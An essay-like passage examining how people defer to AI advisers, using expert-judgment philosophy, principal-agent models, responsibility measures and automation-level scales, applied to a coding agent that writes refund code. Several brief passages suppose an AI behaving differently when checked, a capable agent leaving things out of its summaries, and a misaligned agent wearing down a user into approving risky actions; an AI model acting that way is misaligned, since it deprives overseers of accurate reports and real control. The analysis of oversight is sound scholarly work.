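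An expert's arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson can't tell whether they are true. But when two experts disagree, the layperson can notice that one keeps answering objections while the other never does, and may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since well-coached witnesses have both. They are even poorer signs in a language model, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Having two AI systems argue against each other might help more than hearing one argue its own case, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

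A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert would sometimes have caught the first one's error. Goldman argues that if the second expert is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the agreement adds nothing, however reliable the second expert is. Suppose a reviewing model approves 95% of good code and 20% of flawed code, and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that her code is good. One approval raises that probability to about 83%. An independent approval from an equally good reviewer would raise it to about 96%, but approval from a copy that makes the same mistakes would leave it at 83%. With a second model from a different company, the probability would likely end up somewhere in between, since the two models learned from much of the same text.

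Third-party appraisals include degrees and professional licences for people, and benchmark results and outside audts for AI systems. The AI evidence is better in one way, because an auditor can test a model on ten thousand problems, which nobody could do with a surgeon. But an old score can stay attached to a product whose model has since changed, whereas a diploma stays with the person who earned it. An appraisal also depends on an appraiser who can recognise good work, so it may be worth very little on tasks that no human can judge.

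Goldman considered evidence of an adviser's interests one of the easier kinds for a layperson to find. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work without social or economic pressure. But the companies that build them are under heavy economic pressure, which customers can easily see. It is much harder to see whether training has left a model with a tendency to please its user or to pass tests by any means available.

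Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 had no way to judge it, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. A layperson who watches someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. Track records should work especially well for judging AI, because software can answer thousands of questions with known outcomes.

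### What a track record can prove

If an adviser's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when p is small, so after n checked cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. With 300 such cases, the limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 if one of the answers is wrong.

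If each case takes ten minutes to check, 30,000 cases take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. A shop doesn't need a bound that strict for most of its software, but a payment company that handles a million refunds a year might, because even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a hundred wrong refunds.

Patients trust surgeons even though no surgeon does 30,000 hip replacements in a career. They consider the surgeon's record, but also the surgeon's training and liability, and they have a rough sense of how human beings fail. It would be unfair to demand that AI earn trust from its record alone when no human adviser does. But most people know much less about how AI systems fail, so trust in AI has to depend more on its record.

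The calculation assumes that a checker would notice any error. If the checker notices only half of them, 30,000 apparently clean cases bound the true rate at 1 in 5,000. If nobody notices a certain kind of error, no number of clean cases can limit how common it might be. For example, when underpaid customers never realise they were underpaid, the record shows no errors. For some questions, such as whether a long-term economic plan was better than the one a government rejected, nobody will ever observe the outcome.

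An adviser's record also has to come from cases like the one being decided. A record of 30,000 domestic refunds is weak evidence about cross-border ones, and a new version of the model may need a new record. An adviser could behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking, and then the record would show only how it behaves during checks. Checking a random sample of real cases after the adviser has finished them largely solves this problem for refunds. It doesn't work for an action that happens once and can't be undone, because the check would come too late to prevent any harm.

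### Facts and values

So far the adviser has been right or wrong about facts. The refund rule depends partly on facts, such as how often customers send two requests by mistake, and partly on whether the customer or the shop should bear the cost when it is unclear what the customer wants. Many philosophers think that deferring on the second kind of question is different from deferring on facts.

Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Her belief may be true and well founded, but according to Hills she lacks moral understanding, the grasp of why something is wrong that would let her explain it and reach a sound view in a new case. Hills thinks this understanding matters for acting well, so we have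 reason to work moral questions out for ourselves even when someone reliable could tell us the answer.

Sarah McGrath argued that the same unease poses a puzzle for moral realists, who believe there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, it is hard to see why taking an expert's word about them should seem worse than taking a chemist's word about chemistry. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a solution by explaining our suspicion of moral deference in terms of our suspicion of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to answer the question than we are.

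These explanations have different implications for a possible future AI that is wiser about ethics than any human. If the only problem with moral deference is that our advisers are our peers, deferring to this AI would be fine. On Hills's account, something would still be missing, because the people following it wouldn't understand why they were acting as they did. In practice, it would be hard to know that such an AI existed. People can't check a moral judgment the way they could check a claim about Santa Fe by standing in the street there. They would have to judge the AI's ethics by their own, and would rate it lower wherever it had understood something they hadn't.

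Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious candidate. A shop's refund policy is probably not one of these matters, so the owner can leave it to an accountant without losing anything she should care about. But people who defer on what to value have given up the part of the tool proposal that was supposed to keep them safe, even if they defer on nothing else.

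### Choosing whom to trust, and being able to stop

The strongest case for calling deference a decision is that the deferring person still chooses an adviser, a task and a period, and can choose them well or badly. A more suspicious colleague might have chosen another agent, or not let it handle payments at all, so her own judgment makes a difference. Hardwig thought that everyone has to depend on others somewhere but can choose where to be independent. Requiring the developer to judge every rule herself would set a standard that no minister, patient or physicist meets, and choosing a trustworthy adviser may well help the shop more than reading the code would.

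Ordinary speech supports this view too. A man who takes statins on his doctor's recommendation, without being able to assess the trials, will say that he decided to take them, and that seems right. But he knew what the recommendation was. The developer never received a recommendation about double refunds, so she can claim only to have accepted whatever the agent wrote, much as a diner who asks the chef to choose has decided to eat whatever is served but hasn't decided on a particular dish.

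A different worry is that, over time, renewing an arrangement with an agent may not be a fresh decision to trust it. Suppose the developer renews every month for five years. Whether her renewals were judgments about the agent depends on what she would have done if its error rate had risen a hundredfold after two years. If she would have seen the complaints and stopped using it, they were. If the errors were of a kind that she and her customers never notice, she would have renewed whether or not the agent deserved it. She always had the right to revoke her trust but could never have found a reason to do so, and on this view her choice was empty, at least after the first month.

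A decision can be real without being revocable at every moment. A patient under general anaesthetic for a hip operation can't change her mind for two hours, and someone who donates a kidney can't get it back. But the hip patient knew roughly what would happen, the operation ended, and she can tell whether her hip still hurts. An open-ended arrangement to defer to an adviser covers questions that nobody had thought of when it began, and the longer it runs, the less the original choice explains the adviser's answers.

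Revoking trust also takes a workable alternative, not just a reason. Lange worries that people who defer to AI lose their own expertise, and after five years the shop may employ nobody who can write refund code. The developer could switch to another agent, but she might have to rely on the present one to judge whether the new one is any good. She would still be free to stop deferring, but only as a worker in a town with one employer is free to resign, without a good alternative.

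Someone else can sometimes revoke the authority a person has delegated. In England, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who granted it loses the mental capacity to supervise it. A lasting power of attorney continues only if a public office has registered it, and a court can remove an attorney who abuses it. An independent auditor with the power to withdraw an AI agent could protect the developer in much the same way, if the auditor can tell a bad refund rule from a good one.

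## Formal models of the human share in a decision

A right to refuse gives its holder, whether the developer or an auditor, less control than most people would guess. Economists and engineers have built models that quantify the gap. In all of them, a person keeps formal authority (the right to decide), but real authority (actual control over what happens) can pass to someone or something else without anyone breaking a rule.

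### What a right of refusal controls

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums in which only an official can propose a budget and residents accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. The official wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because he runs the schools and sincerely believes in them.

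Take a single voter whose ideal budget is 30, and who minds overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. She accepts a proposal x if it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback q:

|x − 30| ≤ |q − 30|

If the fallback is 0, she accepts anything up to 60. An official who knows this proposes 60, and she votes yes although she is no better off than if she had refused. If the fallback is 20, she accepts nothing above 40, so he proposes 40.

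Romer and Rosenthal proved that a lower fallback leads to an equal or higher approved budget, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants. A weaker veto can therefore leave the voter better off. If she wants a budget of 30 and the official needs her approval for all spending, she gets 60. If he may spend 20 without asking anyone, she gets 40, which is closer to what she wants. She can hold out for the smaller budget because rejecting his proposal would leave 20 instead of nothing.

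The developer's fallback is to keep the old refund software and lose some hours. If the old software is failing, she'll accept almost anything that works. Her coding agent presumably isn't biased toward large budgets, but the range of proposals she would accept doesn't depend on the proposer's motives. With a fallback of 0, every proposal from 0 to 60 would pass, and something other than the voter's judgment determines which one she gets.

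The developer has one advantage over the voter. The voter can only accept or reject the official's proposal, whereas the developer can ask the agent for three versions. A voter who could choose among budgets of 20, 45 and 60 would take 20, which is within 10 of the voter's ideal. Having several versions helps the developer only if they differ in the respect that matters and she can see that they do. The model also assumes that voters know exactly what they are voting on. The developer didn't know there was a refund rule to judge, so her veto placed no limit on what that rule could be.

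To apply the model to AI-assisted work, a researcher would need to know what operators wanted before they saw the proposal and how much worse off refusing would have left them. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their own model in Oregon, where each school district's fallback grew by 6% a year from a base that dated back to its 1916 spending. Fallbacks therefore varied widely for reasons that current officials couldn't influence. An employer could create similar variation by giving some developers, chosen at random, a quick way to get a second version. If the other developers approved code further from what they had said they wanted, the difficulty of refusing would be partly determining what they approved.

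### When checking stops paying

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, dropped the assumption that the person with the veto knows what she is approving. Their model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent who investigates possible projects on her behalf and recommends one. (An economist's agent is anyone who acts for a principal, so an AI agent can play the part.)

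The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which she can raise by working harder, and the agent learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, she approves his favourite, because picking blindly could be worse. In the simplest version, his favourite is also hers with probability α, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. Her expected payoff, where g(E) is the cost of her effort, is

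E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

She should keep raising E until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain from it:

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E)

The left side is small when the agent is well informed and shares the principal's preferences, since checking helps her only if he found nothing or prefers an option that is worse for her.

Suppose that the cost of effort is B·E²/2, a form chosen here for easy arithmetic. The principal's best choice is then E = 1 − αe. Let α be 0.9. If the agent learns the options half the time, the principal should be informed in 55% of cases. If he learns them 99% of the time, she should be informed in only about 11%, and he then has real authority in 88% of cases, up from about 23%. Her expected payoff still rises, from 0.60B to 0.90B. On these assumptions, checking more than this would not be worth the effort to her.

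Being busy has the same effect. If reviewing for several agents triples the cost of her effort, E falls from 11% to below 4%.

The model's main weakness is that Aghion and Tirole treat α as given. A user of a new AI tool doesn't know how often its choices match her own, and can learn this only by checking. If she checks 11% of jobs, she makes eleven checks in a hundred jobs, which is enough to distinguish a tool that agrees with her nine times in ten from one that agrees half the time. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.8 with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 70 checks, or more than 600 jobs. If she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she keeps checking at the low rate suited to 0.9 and gets 0.54B instead of the 0.90B she expected. A sensible operator would therefore check far more often than the formula implies at the start, and again after each change of AI model, because she also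 learns α from those checks.

The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project never does the principal real harm. If a bad proposal causes her a loss of L, approving without looking makes sense only when αB is greater than (1 − α)L. With α at 0.9, she should refuse once L exceeds nine times B. A loss that large is unlikely from a change to a web page's layout but quite possible from code that deletes customer records. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case, in which an uninformed principal withholds approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. Her veto is then useful even though she can't choose the project herself, provided she can verify the evidence, and a passing test may not be enough if the agent wrote it.

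In formal models of delegation, a main argument for leaving subordinates alone is that an employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so close supervision reduces his initiative. This argument probably doesn't carry over to software, because a coding agent doesn't obviously put in less effort when someone will read its work.

Another of their results would matter a great deal if an AI system had aims of its own. A subordinate gains from making his boss's investigation easier only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his benefit he can expect to keep when she chooses. At e = 0.99, this condition almost never holds. A very capable agent, unlike a tool with no aims, would therefore have a reason to leave things out of its summary if its aims differed even slightly from its user's.

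Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start work without approval and the principal can stop him later at a cost. This is close to having a human on the loop. Suppose that getting her way is worth 10 to the principal on most jobs and 100 on a few, and that reversing a project costs her 30. She steps in only on the few. On the rest, the agent's choice stands even when she has seen it and would have chosen differently.

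Approval logs alone can't determine the model's parameters. In the model, a principal rejects a proposal only when she is informed (probability E) and disagrees (probability 1 − α), so the refusal rate is E(1 − α). A refusal rate of 1.1% fits both a fairly diligent reviewer with a good tool (E = 0.11, α = 0.9) and an idle reviewer with a poor one (E = 0.022, α = 0.5). To tell these cases apart, operators would have to work out their own answers on a random sample of jobs before seeing the tool's, which would give α. Planted errors could then be used to estimate E.

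### Measuring what the human adds

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a single number for the human's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, defined it as

human share = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken, and the automation variables are everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

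H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely commands has 10. The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know everything the machine did. It is 0 if the machine's output lets us predict the action perfectly, and 1 if the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

They applied the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to a human operator. The machine and the operator each receive separate, noisy evidence. The sensitivity of each is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target in that evidence. The calculation assumes an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and weighs its classification perfectly against her own evidence.

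When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor machine gives her little information. Douer and Meyer found that her share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive. She still has the final say over every shot, but a rational person in her place would nearly always do what the machine recommends.

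The share goes up again if the operator's and the machine's valuations of the outcomes differ greatly. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is under 10% when both weigh mistakes alike, but 40–50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold. An operator who dreads hitting a civilian far more than the designers did has good reason to discount the machine's classification, however sensitive it is. In this model, as with α in Aghion and Tirole's, a tool whose built-in values match its user's leaves her with less to do, so success at building such tools would reduce the human share.

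In-the-loop and on-the-loop designs can produce the same score for the human's share in a decision, because the operator combines the same evidence in both. Scales of automation usually put the two designs on different levels. Douer and Meyer note that their result ignores time, which is a large omission. An operator with four seconds to stop a missile may not decide in time, in which case the on-the-loop design fires and the in-the-loop design waits.

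### Testing the measure

Suppose a user lets a coding agent execute 97% of the commands it proposes, a rate taken from usage records, and blocks the other 3% at random. Suppose also that each proposal carries 10 bits of information. Once the proposal is known, only 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain, about whether she blocked it. The total uncertainty about the outcome is those 0.19 bits plus 97% of 10, or 9.89. Her share is 0.19/9.89, about 2%. If the agent works in larger steps and each proposal carries 20 bits, her share falls to 1% although her behaviour hasn't changed. The model therefore captures the effect of delegating larger steps, since a yes or no carries at most one bit however much it approves.

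But this user's 2% is entirely noise. If she decided each command by coin toss, her share would rise to 17%, and if she blocked 99% of them at random, it would be 45%. A user who carefully reads every command, finds nothing wrong and approves them all scores 0, the same as one who approves them all without reading them.

A checker who does refuse things can also score 0. Suppose she blocks every command that would delete a backup and allows the rest. Anyone who knows her rule can predict the action from the proposal, so there is no remaining uncertainty about the action to attribute to her. She may well have saved the company, but on this measure she contributed less than the user who blocked commands at random. People score higher by bringing in information that the machine lacks, as the weapon operator does with her separate evidence. Good judgment about the machine's own output earns no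 credit, though it is most of what a code reviewer has to offer.

The measure also does not count the user's instructions as part of her share. Suppose her instruction narrows the 1,024 possible commands to eight. Knowing it then removes about 69% of the uncertainty about what the computer does. Her share is still 2%, because the instruction has already shaped the agent's proposal, so its influence is counted as the machine's. Someone who thinks that setting the goal is enough to make a person the decision-maker will find the measure almost irrelevant, with some justification.

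The result also depends on how finely we describe the action. If we describe it only as a choice among four equally likely refund rules, a proposal carries 2 bits and the random blocker's share is 9%. If we count every difference in the text of the code, a change of twelve thousand lines carries so many bits that her share is practically zero. Neither description is wrong, and the formula doesn't determine which to use, so a company could pick whichever gives the share it prefers.

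A company could easily compute the share from its logs, which record each proposal and its outcome. For the result to be meaningful, the company would need to show users some of the same proposals again weeks later, because a refusal reflects a judgment if the user repeats it and is probably noise otherwise. The formula also assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable way over the period measured, which is a strong assumption when the model behind a product may change every few months. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the result stabilizes.

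### Theory, behaviour and feeling in the laboratory

The ideal operator is an assumption, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared that operator with 60 students. The students played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected factory items according to the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's classification of each item. For half of the students the overlap was large, which made them poor judges. Every student worked with both a poor classifier and a good one, and rated their own contribution after each.

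In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with two good classifiers. One weighted mistakes the same way the students' pay did. The other gave so much weight to missed defects that it flagged 80% of items, about half of them wrongly.

| Student | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
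| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares, calculated from six averages. Despite this correlation, the prediction was far off in the case that matters most for powerful AI, where weak judges use a strong tool. These judges should have contributed 12% but contributed more than 40% because they overrated themselves. In the first experiment, the students in this group reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the good classifier, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by always following it.

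This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that people may keep a larger share of the decision than the theory allows but make worse decisions as a result. The finding may not apply to the developer, because she had no view of her own about double refunds to overrate, whereas the students had their own evidence on every item and learned within seconds whether they were right.

The students' sense of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share across the same six averages. But the statistical analysis indicates that this sense depended mainly on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on what they had contributed. If that holds outside the laboratory, a user who underestimates her tool will feel that she decides more than she does.

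### Scoring a single decision

Entropy describes a distribution, so it can't measure how much a person contributed to a single event, which is what an accident inquiry has to establish. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, kept the entropy formula as an average for repeated tasks and added two measures for single cases.

The first concerns information. It compares three estimates of how likely the possible situations are: one from the machine's evidence alone, one from the person's alone, and one that combines them correctly. The person's share is

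D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the combined estimate is the same as the machine's, the person added nothing.

The second measure rates how reasonable her action was. It is e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected value of an action given everything she knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and clearly worse ones score close to 0.

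In one example, a fifth of the cases are real signals, and a warning system flags a case. The chance of a signal is 72% based on the system's evidence alone and 1% based on the person's. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. She ignores the warning, but the signal turns out to be real, and she loses 20 points. Her share of the information is 79%, so the decision was mostly hers. It was also reasonable, since the expected value was 7.6 for ignoring the warning and −8.4 for acting on it.

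Separating the two questions is an improvement, because inquiries tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. But the second score has a technical flaw, which is that it depends on the units used for the payoffs. In the example, acting on the warning scores almost 0. Dividing all the payoffs by ten changes nothing about the situation, yet it raises the score to 0.2.

To use these measures on AI-assisted work, an investigator would need a record of what the operator knew apart from what she learned from the tool, and an estimate of how much she cared about each outcome. Few companies are likely to have either. The developer had no information of her own about the refund rule, so her share would be 0, but her approval could still score 1 for reasonableness if the agent's track record was good.

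## Scales of automation as tests of where tool use ends

An engineer can determine a product's level of automation from its design, without any record of what its user knew or wanted. That makes the scales easy to apply, and engineers have used them first for undersea robots, then for cars, and now for AI agents. If one of the scales marked the point where a tool becomes an autonomous system, it could settle much of the argument about the developer and her refund code.

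### From no help to no say

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list comparing the abilities of people and machines. He rated people better at improvising and exercising judgment, and machines better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. In his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, calls the list obviously out of date. He also recalls that in the 1970s most people still thought of a system as either automated or not.

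*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes automation as a range of levels. Sheridan and Verplank were studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, at a time when nobody could build a robot that did such work alone. Most people now cite a shortened version of their scale, which Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

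| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
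| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

The scale does not mark where a tool becomes an autonomous system, and several dividing lines are reasonable. Karnofsky's tool displays an answer and leaves the user to act on it, so it stops at level 4. Someone who asks only for a human in the loop would also count level 5 as tool use, and someone content with a human on the loop would include level 6.

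Between levels 5 and 6, the operator's inaction changes from blocking an action to allowing it. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful, and its operator has time to read 50. At level 5 the other 150 wait, including about three of the harmful ones. At level 6 those 150 go ahead. At level 7 all 200 go ahead before she hears about them, and she has to undo whatever she can.

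But an operator with 150 proposals waiting and a deadline may approve the rest without reading them. The system is still at level 5, but about three harmful actions then happen, just as at level 6, except that the records now show she approved each one. Level 6 has a similar gap. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that, in the 1978 description of this level, the computer informs the human of an action in plenty of time to stop it. This assumes that she is watching, and the original table doesn't list a way for her to stop the action.

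Moving from level 5 to level 7 does not always reduce the human's control. A writer whose software corrects a spelling and underlines the change is at level 7, but she can reverse it in a second. She has more control than someone at level 5 who approves an irrevocable bank transfer after reading one line.

At the low end of the scale, a machine can have a great deal of influence without acting. At level 3, for example, a program might pick three candidates from 300 applications for a manager to interview. She chooses whom to hire, but the program has already rejected 297 people. It has the same kind of power over her choice that the official who alone could propose a school budget had over voters. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other can't find out what they were. They conclude that the levels don't run in order from less autonomy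 to more.

### Controlling what the human knows

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly dealt with this problem in their 2000 paper. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and gave each function its own level of automation. A system could then have a high level of automation for some functions and a low level for others.

At a hypothetical water company, an engineer decides each morning which pipe to repair. Software chooses which sensors to read and uses the readings to estimate the leak risk for every pipe. She picks the pipe and sends the crew, so choice and action are at level 1. But if the software never reads the sensors in one district, she will never send a crew there, and her screen won't show why.

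How bad this is depends on the kind of automation. Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguished software that highlights some of the incoming information, leaving the rest in view, from software that filters it and may hide the rest. If the software only highlights, the engineer can see that pipe 40 has lost pressure even though it was ranked low, so she can disagree with the ranking. If it filters out pipe 40, she can't do this without going back to the sensors.

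Scoring the functions separately is therefore a clear improvement for anyone who wants to know whether a human is deciding. It shows that a rule such as "the human always makes the final choice" protects only one of the four functions. But it also means that no single threshold marks where tool use ends. A system with complete control over information and none over action counts as a tool under Karnofsky's definition, but it could steer its user toward almost any decision.

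The developer's agent was highly automated on every function while it worked. It found the old refund code, interpreted it, chose a rule and wrote it. At the release, choosing and writing the rule dropped to level 5, because the code could not go live without her approval. Finding and interpreting the code stayed at a high level, because she knew it only from the summary and the test results.

### Who has to watch

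SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, rates driving automation from 0 to 5 and draws a line between levels 2 and 3. It counts levels 0 to 2 as support for a driver and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car also watches the road, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car can drive itself without a driver's help in the conditions it was built for, and at level 5 it can do so everywhere.

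On an open motorway, level 2 and level 3 cars look the same to a passer-by, since both steer and brake by themselves. The difference is that the driver of a level 2 car has a duty to watch the road, so if a lorry stops ahead and neither the car nor the driver reacts, the failure is the driver's.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because it matches the reason for having a human there. Applied to software, it would make an agent a tool only while its operator is responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. The developer did not have that responsibility while the agent was writing, so for those hours it resembled a level 3 car that could alert her to take over. She became responsible again at the release.

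But a driver may fail to perform this duty. SAE assigns the level by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a level 2 car remains level 2 even if its driver falls asleep. Buterin's complaint about the car whose owner falls asleep inside applies to the owner as much as to the car, but the scale doesn't record whether the owner is awake.

### Roles for the users of AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) focus on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and name five roles the user can have. They illustrate each role with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

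- At L1 the user is an *operator*, in a more hands-on sense than the word has had so far. She plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries or completes her code, and does nothing until she accepts.
- At L2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it directly, and the two divide the tasks. She can take over the agent's part whenever she likes.
- At L3 she is a *consultant*. The agent leads, asks for her expertise and preferences, and revises when she objects. She can pause it, but she may have no way to edit its work or take over.
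- At L4 she is an *approver*. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and comes to her only when it can't continue alone, for example because it needs a password or her consent to a consequential action. She can list beforehand which actions need consent.
- At L5 she is an *observer*, with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

The move from L3 to L4 probably matters most for who decides. An L3 agent may ask the user how she wants the report formatted. An L4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points, asks her to confirm, and offers alternatives if she refuses. She has a veto at both levels, but she has to form a view before seeing an answer only at L3.

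Feng and his co-authors worry about L4 themselves. They ask how designers could prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and how anyone would detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades a bored user to approve risky actions. They also see a reason to allow L5 in some cases, because a user who cannot follow complex material may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Douer and Meyer found that students using a good classifier did worse than the classifier did alone, which suggests that this can happen with very simple material too.

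The framework's definition of a user weakens the scale as a test of human control, because the user can be another AI system. An agent that waits for consent before every consequential step is at L4 whether a person or a second model gives it, so a low level doesn't show that a human was involved.

### Rating the task instead of the machine

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates tasks rather than products. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of everything that people do in AI research, modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations. The first version lists more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rates each from 0 to 5 (also called AL0 to AL5) for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since rated its own research work on the scale.

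At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 1 it is occasionally convenient, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a human directs and fully reviews. At level 3 AI *collaborates*, doing large parts of the task under close direction while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4 it *leads*, completing most of the task from a high-level request while the human supervises, corrects it and approves the output. At level 5 it is *autonomous*, working from end to end with little or no human involvement.

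The human stops making the decisions between levels 3 and 4, so someone who cares about decisions would draw the line there. Someone who cares about supervision would draw it between 4 and 5, but "little" involvement is hard to tell from light supervision. The refund job fits the description of a 4, since it began with a high-level request and ended with an approval. But the developer corrected nothing in between, and if her approval was a formality, the job was closer to a 5. Epoch concedes that the ratings are quite subjective.

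The table places the refund job on every scale. The driving levels apply only by analogy.

| Scale | Where tool use could end | While the agent wrote the code | At the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | After level 4, 5 or 6 | 9 for the refund rule, which the summary left out | 5 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | No single line | High on all four functions | High on information, 5 on choice and action |
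| SAE driving levels | Between 2 and 3 | 3, it worked unwatched | 2, she had the duty to check |
| Feng and colleagues | After L3, if the user must form a view first | L4 | L4 |
| Epoch AI | Between 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 | 4 for the whole job | 4 for the whole job |

### What a level leaves out

Every scale records the role the design gives a human, so the developer's ratings at the release would have been the same even if she had read all the code. Changing the level of automation can't close the verification gap either.

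The scale also omits the size of the step being approved. If the agent had stopped for approval after every thirty lines, it would still have been at level 5, but the developer would have faced 400 approvals, or more than thirteen hours' work at two minutes each. According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages and covered "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Conversely, a company that wants to look cautious can define the task as a whole software release and truthfully say that a human approves every one.

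The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2012 after reviewing military research on levels of autonomy. It found the levels of little help to designers. A mission involves many functions at once, some with a human in the loop and others without, so one system can be at several levels at the same time. The board wanted designers to write down which functions and responsibilities go to the human and which to the computer. The refund job also operates at more than one level, with one rule at level 9 inside a release at level 5.

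In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw, who co-wrote the 2011 article, published a list of myths about autonomous systems, one of which was that autonomy has a single dimension. The 2011 article had already distinguished self-sufficiency, or how much a machine can do without help, from self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A robot that can do every part of a job and starts only on command is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. The coding agent was close to that description, since it needed no help with the refund software but wrote none until the developer asked.

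Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objected in 2020 to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He plotted the two on separate axes. A piano gives its player a lot of control with little automation, and an airbag is the opposite. A modern digital camera has a lot of both, since it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. He wanted designers to aim for that combination.

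The camera is a good example of a complex tool that is still a tool. But the example works so well because the photographer sees the picture at once and can judge it without knowing anything about exposure, which the developer can't do with refund software. Shneiderman's chart shows that high automation and high control can go together, which the older scale didn't show, but a product achieves both only if its user can judge the result.

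### What a level can enforce

Sheridan has answered some of this criticism by saying that he never meant the scale as guidance for design. Johnson and colleagues also quote him as saying that people took the published levels "more seriously than were expected". This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but it doesn't help the people who now use levels to decide what to build or permit.

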